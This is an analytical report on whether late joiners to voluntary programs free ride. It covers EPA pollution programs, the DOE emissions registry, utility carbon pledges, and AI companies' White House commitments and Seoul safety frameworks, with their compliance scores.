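The low response rate may also have biased the comparison between early and late joiners. Roughly 64 of the 150 reporting members answered the questionnaire (43 percent), compared with 42 of about 800 other members (5 percent). If members that joined in 1994 and later lost interest ignored the questionnaire, while new members that had not yet reported answered it, the early joiners in the sample would be mostly those that had stayed committed. Early joiners would then look more diligent than they were. Delmas and Keller call their results "suggestive rather than definitive."

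The findings on motives are more convincing. Members that said they joined because membership was free were less likely to report. Members that wanted better relations with the EPA and new waste-reduction techniques were more likely to report, as were those whose chief executive supported the program. These motives made a difference even among members that joined in the same year. Later entrants were smaller on average and more likely to have joined because it was free. An official looking for likely free riders might therefore learn more from a member's reasons for joining than from its joining date.

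The study also did not measure waste. It classified companies as free riders based on whether they filed reports, so a company that halved its waste without reporting it would count as a free rider, and one that reported no progress would not. The study had no non-members for comparison, so it can't show whose participation was symbolic.

### Why small polluters might free ride

The EPA's 33/50 program for toxic chemicals allows a better test because the law required factories to report their emissions. However, late joiners may simply have received their invitations later. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) reports that the EPA first invited 600 firms, which it chose for their large emissions of the 17 targeted chemicals. Of the 396 plants that joined in 1991, 298 belonged to those firms, compared with 68 of the 388 that joined in 1992.

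Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, use the program to test a theory about which members free ride. In their model, even legal pollution hurts a company by attracting inspections, complaints and bad publicity. Joining a program reduces this harm, because regulators inspect members less often and the public thinks better of them. But members also attract extra scrutiny, and those that pollute heavily risk being called greenwashers, firms that make false claims about their environmental record. This risk grows quickly with emissions and, above some threshold, outweighs the goodwill that comes with membership.

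In an invented example, each ton that a non-member emits costs it $20 in trouble of this kind. A member's first ton costs $10, and each further ton costs 10 cents more than the one before, so after 100 tons the next one also costs $20. The first ton emitted saves a small plant $28 in pollution control and a large plant $40, and each further ton saves 10 cents less. Plants keep emitting until the next ton would cost more than it saves.

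| | Tons emitted outside the program | Tons emitted as a member | Tons emitted as a member if scrutiny doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Large plant | 200 | 150 | 100 |

Joining makes the small plant pollute more and the large plant pollute less. If scrutiny doubles, so that each further ton costs a member an extra 20 cents, the threshold falls to 50 tons and the small plant stops free riding. This is why Zhang and Khanna claim that more public scrutiny means fewer free riders.

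In the example, though, the large plant would leave the program. Membership saved it $250 a year under the original scrutiny, but would cost it $500 a year more than staying out once scrutiny doubled. The plant would go back to emitting 200 tons, and the two plants together would emit 260 tons instead of 240. The numbers are invented, but in the model itself, joining pays only for plants whose emissions are fairly close to the threshold. Lowering the threshold can therefore drive away the largest polluters, whose membership does the most good.

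### The threshold in the 33/50 data

Zhang and Khanna tested the model on 8,670 plants from 1991 to 1996. They couldn't observe the threshold, so they tried every possible value and kept the one that best explained which plants joined. For plants that joined in 1991, the threshold was about 81,000 pounds a year of the targeted chemicals. Members above the threshold emitted 55 percent less than they would have as non-members, while members below it emitted 113 percent more.

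The size of the second effect is hard to believe. The equation applies it to the change in emissions in each year of membership, so after two years a small member would emit more than four times as much as a comparable non-member. The estimated increase for the 1991 joiners also ranges from about 50 percent to about 140 percent across versions of the analysis. When the researchers included plants that joined later, small members generally appeared to have cut their emissions or changed them little.

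The study did not measure public scrutiny either. It found that large and small members behaved differently, which fits the theory, but large plants may also have had more cheap cuts to make. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* presents the finding as evidence that companies cut pollution because the public was watching. The data support only the narrower conclusion that the program's apparent effect depended on how much a plant polluted.

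Zhang and Khanna also ran the analysis separately by the year plants joined. The table shows the average effect on plants of all sizes that joined in each period.

| Joined in | Plants | Average emissions per year | Change relative to non-members | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 396 | 166,000 pounds | −25% | −35% to −14% |
| 1992 | 388 | 69,000 pounds | −42% | −55% to −26% |
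| 1993–1995 | 152 | 45,000 to 89,000 pounds | −79% | −92% to −48% |

These effects grow over time, whereas they should shrink toward zero if late joiners were mostly symbolic members. The last row deserves little weight because it fails a standard test of the method's validity, and a cut of 79 percent a year is not credible. The 1991 and 1992 estimates overlap enough that the two groups may have performed equally well. Still, the table does not support the idea that those who joined after the first year did less.

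The clearest sign of free riding comes from small plants that joined in the first year. Based on the model, one might instead expect it among later joiners, because they were smaller polluters and small polluters are the suspected free riders. For 1992 joiners, the researchers' interval for the threshold runs from about 1,100 pounds to 1.5 million, which is too wide to show which of those plants were free riding.

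Other evidence suggests that many members did change their practices. McGuire and colleagues followed about 12,000 plants from 1991 to 2013. During the program, members were between 9 and 35 percent more likely than non-members to adopt various methods of reducing pollution, including for chemicals the program did not target. After it ended, members were no more likely than non-members to prevent pollution at its source. They were still more likely to recycle their waste, burn it for energy or treat it, but they shifted toward treatment, the one the EPA preferred least.

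### Energy bills at Climate Wise and registry plants

Morgenstern and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau data on individual plants to study manufacturers in Climate Wise and the federal emissions registry, known as 1605(b) after a section of the 1992 Energy Policy Act. They could match 2,311 plants to Climate Wise members and 1,791 to companies that reported to the registry. Most registry participants were missing because they were power companies or other firms outside manufacturing.

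The researchers used propensity score matching to deal with self-selection. They estimated how likely each plant was to join from its size, energy costs and growth, and in some versions its region and industry. They paired each member with a non-member that was about equally likely to join and compared how the two plants' energy spending changed. Matching corrects for differences recorded in the data, but not for others, such as a manager's enthusiasm for saving energy.

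The published version of *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2011) reports that neither program had much effect on fuel spending. Registry members spent 4 to 8 percent less on electricity than their matched plants, and the difference lasted at least three years. Climate Wise members spent 3 to 5 percent more, but the difference disappeared after two years. They may have replaced fuel burned on site with electricity, which would reduce a plant's direct emissions even if the power station emitted more. Alternatively, they may have been growing faster than their matched plants.

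These results combine all joining years, but the 2007 draft also gives separate estimates for the plants that joined in each year. The table shows the change in electricity costs from the year before a plant joined to two years afterwards, relative to non-members. The figures are approximate percentages, with standard errors in brackets, and come from a simpler model that did not use matching.

| Joined in | Registry | Climate Wise |
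|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −9 (3) | +6 (2) |
| 1995 | +6 (6) | +4 (4) |
| 1996 | −17 (14) | +2 (3) |
| 1997 | +4 (5) | −2 (3) |
| 1998 | +4 (6) | +1 (2) |
| 1999 | +5 (7) | +5 (12) |

The registry column resembles the Climate Challenge result. The first year's entrants cut their electricity costs significantly, and no later group did. The estimates for the five later groups, weighted by precision, average an increase of about 4 percent, with an interval from −2 to +9 percent. In Climate Wise, however, the first entrants are the only group whose costs rose significantly. If rising costs are a bad sign, early joiners did worse than late ones in that program.

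Neither column is good evidence about early joiners. The 1994 Climate Wise group contains 809 plants but only eight companies, so one large company's decisions could have produced the result. The registry didn't record joining dates, so the researchers used the first year a company reported. The draft also includes 12 similar estimates for fuel costs. Only one is significant, and it shows an implausible 55 percent increase among the 1999 Climate Wise entrants. When the researchers tried to correct the yearly estimates for unmeasured differences between members and non-members, the results ranged from a 76 percent cut to an 82 percent increase, and the researchers chose not to rely on them.

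### Reporting cuts while emissions rise

Membership in the registry looks less useful when the members are power companies. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared participants' reported reductions with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell over the same period. Joining had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity.

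A company could do this without lying, because the registry, like Climate Challenge, accepted reports on single projects and savings measured against a hypothetical baseline. Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 50 million tons to 53 million as its sales grow, while its program for insulating customers' homes saves 1 million tons that it would otherwise have emitted. The utility can truthfully report a reduction of 1 million tons, but a reader who takes the report as a summary of the whole company would wrongly conclude that its emissions fell. Between 1994 and 2004, the direct reductions reported to the registry grew from 63 million metric tons a year to 277 million, according to Morgenstern and colleagues.

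Kim and Lyon's finding on carbon intensity fits the definition of symbolic participation. The rise in total emissions is weaker evidence, because participants tended to be large firms and may have been growing faster. Kim and Lyon mainly compare participants with non-participants, so their results don't show whether the selective reporters mostly joined early or late.

They also found that companies under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to participate, perhaps because those groups saw the registry as greenwash. This counts against the theory that firms join such programs late to avoid criticism, because joining offers little protection if the critics consider the program a sham.

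As in Climate Challenge, the hope of credit under a future climate law was another reason to register early. According to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), the Department of Energy tightened the registry's rules in 2006 to make it a rigorous basis for awarding such credits. Congress never passed the national emissions cap that would have given the credits their value. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank that submitted the comments, supported the department's 2025 proposal to rescind the rules on reporting, certification and independent verification.

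Who checks the results may matter more than when a firm joined. Darnall and Sides, whose research EPOnline's *Study* (2008) summarizes, examined more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7 percent better than participants in voluntary programs, and 24 percent better than participants in programs where members monitored themselves. Darnall attributes the difference to free riding in programs without outside checks, though self-monitored programs may also attract firms with weaker records. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, are less negative about voluntary programs but conclude that their measurable effects are usually small.

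### Carbon pledges since 2018

Many US power companies now make climate promises without joining a government program. Xcel Energy, a large utility based in Minneapolis, pledged in December 2018 to supply only carbon-free electricity by 2050, and other utilities followed with their own goals. Companies in other industries have adopted net-zero targets, which commit them to removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as they still emit. Some have set science-based targets, which are meant to match the pace of cuts needed to limit global warming.

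Early joiners are harder to define here because there was no common launch and each company chose its own deadline, starting year and range of emissions to cover. Nobody appears to have published a study that sorts utilities or other companies by when they pledged and compares their later emissions with those of similar companies that made no pledge. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group that wants all US coal plants to close by 2030, found that many utilities were still moving slowly toward clean energy. That finding describes the industry's overall progress, not whether the first companies to pledge have done more.

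Comparing how many early and late pledgers have abandoned their goals would not settle it either, because the early ones have had more time to do so. Suppose that each year 5 percent of the companies that still have a goal drop it, regardless of when they pledged. By 2026, 34 percent of the companies that pledged in 2018 would have dropped their goals, but only 19 percent of those that pledged in 2022. Early pledgers would look less reliable even though the two groups were equally committed. The WasteWise survey had the opposite bias, because the newest members had had too little time to file a report.

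Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing companies the same number of years after each one made its pledge. For utilities, they could use the kind of plant-level data that Heo and colleagues used for Climate Challenge.

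## 2023–2025: the White House AI commitments and how each signing round scored

AI companies began with a shared text, whereas utilities made their carbon pledges one at a time, each on its own terms. Seven AI companies made the same eight promises to the White House in July 2023, eight more made them that September, and Apple made them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on how well their public documents showed them keeping the promises. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0 percent, and the September signers averaged 44.6 percent. This looks like the late-joiner pattern from Climate Challenge, although the September companies signed less than eight weeks after the July group.

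### The eight promises

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the commitments. In plain terms, each company promised to:

- test its systems before release, partly with outside experts (red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses)
- share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers
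- protect its unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft and leaks
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a piece of content
- report its systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
- do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change

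In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July commitments, the White House called them "an important first step" toward meeting the companies' responsibilities. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. An executive order on AI followed, and although the next administration rescinded it, the commitments stayed in place.

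Companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House created no system for monitoring progress. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the July announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. Climate Challenge utilities had to file an annual report, but the AI companies did not have to report on their progress.

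### Who signed, and whose text it was

Companies signed the commitments in three rounds, each on a single date. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on September 12. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

It is not clear who drafted which sentence of the commitments. Fortune described the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration, which suggests bargaining. In May 2023, the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, four companies the White House described as "at the forefront of AI innovation." The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments.

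The wording of the July commitments suggests that the signers shaped the text, or at least that officials wrote it with them in mind. As Wang and colleagues point out, the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Its examples were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, which all belonged to July signers. Under that wording, a company such as Cohere could have signed and never released a model that the promises covered. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one. The September companies accepted promises that had been public for weeks, but whose scope now reached their products.

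### From promises to scores

The commitments are too vague to check directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each based on a passage from the text. A company earned one point for each indicator where its public documents were enough to show that it had done what the passage described. Its score is the share of the 30 points it earned.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at each company's flagship.

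Small differences in wording could decide whether a company earned a point. One indicator is whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. OpenAI earned the point by describing an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic's policy covered tools for managing access but did not specifically mention weights, so Wang and colleagues gave it a 0.

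Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). All four settled the rest by discussion. Just over half of the final scores are 1s, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The actual agreement rate is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though the researchers call it substantial.

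The average score was 53.3 percent in the final version of the study and 52 percent in an earlier version. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 percent. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The averages differ because Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed scores, since it does not build frontier models as far as the researchers know. Counting Palantir as 0 gives 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well and prefer not to describe how, since details could help a thief.

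### Scores by signing round

The table uses the detailed scores for each company, which reproduce the averages that the researchers report for each round. (The paper's running text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 percent each, lower than in the detailed scores.)

| Signed | Companies and scores (percent) | Average | Months until the cutoff for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 | 17 |
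| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 | 15 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 | 5 |

Six of the seven July signers scored higher than every September signer. The exception, Inflection, tied with Adobe and Stability AI for the lowest score across the two 2023 rounds. The gap remains when all eight commitments count equally, regardless of how many indicators each has, with the July signers averaging 66 percent and the September signers 39 percent.

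Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects self-selection, meaning the July signers' business practices fit the commitments better. The July signers also had more time to publish documents, but the researchers think this is a less likely explanation because both groups had over 15 months.

An extra seven weeks probably explains little of the 24-percentage-point gap. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple's score, since the company had only five months. Apple said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not yet provided evidence of doing so, and it scored zero on all four watermarking indicators. With more time, it might have earned some of those points. Apple was also the only company in its signing round, so its score can't show much about late joiners.

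The rounds do not divide neatly by company size either. The first included Anthropic, a start-up that came second overall, while the September round included IBM, Nvidia, Adobe and Salesforce. These four established companies averaged 47.5 percent and the September start-ups Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI averaged 40 percent, a much smaller difference than the gap between the rounds.

### Whether different products explain the gap

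Some commitments made little sense for some signers, such as watermarking for a company that does not generate images. The researchers gave these companies the points by default, which raised the September signers' scores more than the July signers'. According to the explanations in the detailed scores, 27 of the September group's 107 points were default points, compared with 9 of the July group's 145.

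Removing the two commitments with default points, watermarking and weight security, widens the gap between the July and September signers. On the remaining 23 indicators, the July signers averaged 68 percent and the September signers 40 percent.

The remaining indicators may still be unfair to some companies. The researchers scored Palantir and Scale AI on software platforms, because these companies generally do not build models, and Adobe and Stability AI on image generators. A closer comparison limits the September signers to Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, whose flagships were their own language models, as were those of all seven July signers. The table gives the percentage of possible points that each group earned.

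| Commitment (number of indicators) | July signers (7) | September signers (8) | September signers with language models (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (3) | 57 | 21 | 25 |
| Information sharing (4) | 75 | 38 | 38 |
| Model weight security (3) | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Outside reporting of flaws (2) | 71 | 6 | 0 |
| Watermarking (4) | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Public reporting (7) | 76 | 61 | 75 |
| Research on societal risks (4) | 71 | 41 | 50 |
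| Society's greatest challenges (3) | 43 | 33 | 42 |
| All 30 indicators | 69 | 45 | 49 |
| Without watermarking and weight security (23) | 68 | 40 | 47 |

Comparing only similar companies narrows the gap between the signing rounds on the 23 indicators from 28 points to 21. Different products therefore account for some of the gap, but not most of it.

But the gap almost disappears on public reporting, at 76 percent against 75. This is the only commitment in which companies promised to publish anything about their systems, so it is the fairest one to test using public documents. Inflection lowers the July average, but even without it the July signers would reach only 81 percent.

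The July and September signers had similar totals but differed on safety evaluations. Five of the seven July signers earned the point for reporting them, and none of the four September companies did. To earn it, a company had to report tests for severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and not just tests for offensive or biased answers. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had published some safety results, but not on severe risks. Microsoft, a July signer, did not earn the point for the same reason. On the other six indicators, the September companies scored 88 percent and the July signers 76 percent.

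Excluding public reporting and watermarking, the July signers earned 60 percent of the possible points and the four September companies earned 29 percent. The scores alone don't show whether the September companies did less of this work or did it and published less about it.

### When a zero does not mean inaction

Some companies lost points for describing their practices poorly, according to the explanations that accompany the scores. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no points for red-teaming because it did not describe them in enough detail. Adobe tested its image generator internally but scored zero for this testing because it was unclear which risks it covered. IBM sells the kind of security services that the weight security commitment calls for, but it scored zero on all three of the commitment's indicators because it did not clearly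 disclose that it used those services in training its own models.

July signers also lost points this way. Meta wrote that it intended to set up a program to detect insider threats, such as employees who might steal model weights, but gave no evidence that it had. Poor descriptions would explain the gap between the rounds only if they were more common among the September signers.

Wang and colleagues list eight companies that had publicly discussed how they were meeting the commitments. The list includes all seven July signers but only one September signer, Salesforce. Six of the 22 points awarded to Microsoft, a July signer, are based on an update it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A company that had already written such a document for one government would score higher in a study of public documents than one that had not, even if their practices were identical.

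A high score does not prove good conduct. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing round, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The study could not consider this because it excluded press reports and scored a later model, o1, as OpenAI's flagship.

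In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, said that OpenAI's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with its models. This conflicts with the score from Wang and colleagues, who gave OpenAI both points for outside reporting on the grounds that it had expanded the bounty to cover model issues. The program may have changed between the two assessments, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have defined model issues differently.

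More broadly, Stein-Perlman argued that companies technically met most of their commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. He thought a bounty with many such exclusions arguably still complied because the promise was so vague. In the study, all three companies earned at least one point for their bounties.

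These complaints are all about July signers, and they are a reason not to treat the group's 69 percent score as a measure of how well its members kept their promises. They do not show that the September signers behaved better, since journalists and researchers were watching the most prominent companies more closely.

### How companies defended their records

Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this only toward public reporting, because they required information sharing to go beyond public disclosure. Meta still earned three of the four points for information sharing because it belonged to two industry and government groups.

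Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty, but the researchers gave it no point because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. The commitments also mention testing whether models can copy themselves. When Transformer asked Meta about this, a spokesperson said the company did not test for it specifically. Meta did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor.

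Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments. None of these replies is about the gap between the signing rounds.

### No starting scores and no non-signers

The study can't show whether any of the 16 companies participated substantively. It has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed.

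Companies earned some of the points for things they did before they made the commitments. Meta earned two for programs it announced in 2022, one with Carnegie Mellon University on climate change and one that offered free courses in deep learning. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children by belonging to a task force that the cited source dates to 2019. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish progress reports, partly to show what they would not have done without the commitments.

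Suppose the July signers would have scored 65 percent on the day they signed and the September signers 30 percent. The July signers would then have improved by 4 points and the September signers by about 15, so the late joiners would have done more. If the September signers had instead started at 44 percent, they would have barely changed, but their final score would be the same.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the signing date. All six members signed the commitments in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum that same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74.4 percent, and the ten other signers averaged 40.7 percent.

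Inflection was the only July signer outside the forum, and its score of 37 percent is below the September signers' average of 45 percent. If signing early explained the scores, Inflection should have done better. But it is only one company and may have scored low for its own reasons.

Belonging to the forum also directly earned each member two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for having a forum that shares information on risks. But removing those points would lower the members' average by less than 7 percentage points. The points are also related to the pledge, since the commitments ask companies to "establish or join a forum." The July signers may have created the forum because they had signed.

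The best evidence that the gap was there from the start is the guest list for the White House meeting in May 2023. The president and vice president met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the four companies with the highest scores at the end of 2024. Officials had identified them as industry leaders before any company had signed, so their high scores may reflect that position rather than how early they signed.

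The White House may also have decided the order of signing. It said it was "convening additional industry leaders" in September, and it has not explained whether those companies could have signed in July. If it first invited the companies it considered most important, as the EPA did in the 33/50 program, a September signature shows that officials considered a company less important and is little evidence of how willing the company was to sign.

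The gap between the rounds is real, but it is weak evidence that late joiners free ride. A better test would score each company separately on documents from before and after July 2023, and would include developers that never signed, such as Mistral AI and xAI. It could also check whether companies did what their documents described. The older documents would be hard to collect because companies often remove them from their websites, as Wang and colleagues found when gathering their own evidence.

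## 2024–2026: AI safety frameworks from the first companies and from followers

The UK and South Korean governments announced the next international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by a fixed date, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than those in the White House commitments, which covered conduct they could rarely observe. Three companies had already published a framework, so a company could be early either by signing at the summit or by publishing before it.

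### What signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight undertakings. In plain terms, each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
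- describe in advance how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- in the extreme case, neither develop nor release a model if it can't keep the risks below them
- assign staff and resources to this work, and keep improving its methods
- tell the public how it is carrying out the promises and what part outsiders play

The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as February 10, 2025.

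Companies set their own thresholds, much as Climate Challenge utilities chose their own targets. A company could therefore keep the promise about dangerous models by setting its thresholds high. It could also change its approach later, but it had to publicly explain the change and its reasons. The text contains no penalty for breaking a promise.

### Who published a framework, and when

Sixteen organizations signed at the summit. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added more names on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

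METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows which signatories have published a framework.

| Company | Listed as a signatory | First framework | Met the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, days before the summit | Yes |
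| Naver | May 2024 | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | With a draft |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | None that METR counts | No |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | None | No |
| Magic | February 2025 | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Unclear |
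| MiniMax, 01.AI | February 2025 | None | No |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both companies separately from the twelve with frameworks for severe risks.

Ten of the 16 early joiners have published a framework, compared with two of the four late joiners. One more framework from a late joiner would have given that group the higher rate, so the comparison is not evidence about who free rides. Magic, a coding start-up, published its framework months before officials listed it as a signatory, and also before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs.

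The dates are better evidence about whether the pledge had an effect. Six of the early joiners published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the pledge. The pledge came too late to have prompted Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, though Google may have timed its own with the summit in mind. Judged by whether companies published something they otherwise wouldn't have, the pledge worked on the followers but made little difference to the first companies.

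A company could publish its framework on time without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of it.

### How firm the wording is

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records only whether each framework contains each of nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development.

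In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the substance of the same twelve companies' frameworks. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will." One researcher scored three of the four parts, a second scored the part on governance, and two others reviewed everything for consistency.

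| Company | Published | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 9 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 9 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 9 | 20 |
| G42 | After | 9 | 24 |
| Meta | After | 9 | 21 |
| Microsoft | After | 9 | 18 |
| Amazon | After | 8 | 18 |
| xAI | After | 6 | 16 |
| Nvidia | After | 5 | 16 |
| Magic | After | 7 | 11 |
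| Naver | After | 5 | 10 |
| Cohere | After | 4 | 8 |

The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit score 29 percent on average, and the nine followers score 16 percent. The gap is widest on measures to limit risks, such as security against theft and safeguards against misuse (35 percent against 16). It is narrowest on defining thresholds and acceptable levels of risk (23 percent against 15), where no company does well.

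Most of this gap comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored below both G42 and Meta. If it is counted as a follower because it published only days before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI score 34 percent and the other ten companies 16 percent. G42's score also calls for some caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework.

The first companies have also had longer to revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues graded the latest versions available to them. The first companies build some of the most capable models, which gives them more reason to plan for severe risks. Meta and xAI, the two followers that Stelling and colleagues place in the same leading group, average 18.5 percent. Comparing the first companies with only these two followers narrows the gap from 13 points to about 10.

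No company scored well, and even a framework that combined the best provision on every criterion would score only 54 percent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the leading group. G42, for example, promises annual external audits of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, some of the firmest wording could come from symbolic members.

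### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

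| Company | Seoul commitments | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published before Seoul | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Published before Seoul | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published before Seoul | C | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | Published after | D | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed, no framework | D | D− (0.88) | D− | C− |
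| Alibaba Cloud | Never signed | D− | D− (0.87) | D− | C− |
| xAI | Published after | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Never signed | D | F (0.47) | F | D− |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three companies that published first hold the top three places in the index. The index also includes two companies that never signed, a comparison missing from the study of the White House commitments. Those two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but published nothing, average 0.61, even though the reviewers gave some credit for signing. With two companies in each group, this is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if Z.ai's and Mistral's signatures were symbolic.

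Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. It found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, and the company didn't return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. Meta and xAI both signed at the summit and first published safety frameworks in February 2025, so neither date explains why they moved in opposite directions.

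The index is imperfect evidence about pledges. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies whose model weights anyone can download, since their customers add their own safety controls. The index also isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's grades, because its frameworks section uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though the reviewers did their own scoring.

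### Whether companies use their frameworks

There is much less evidence about whether companies use their frameworks than about what the frameworks say. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. On this measure, Meta, a follower, is ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the first companies. But Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to the survey, and outsiders can't inspect the procedures of any of the five.

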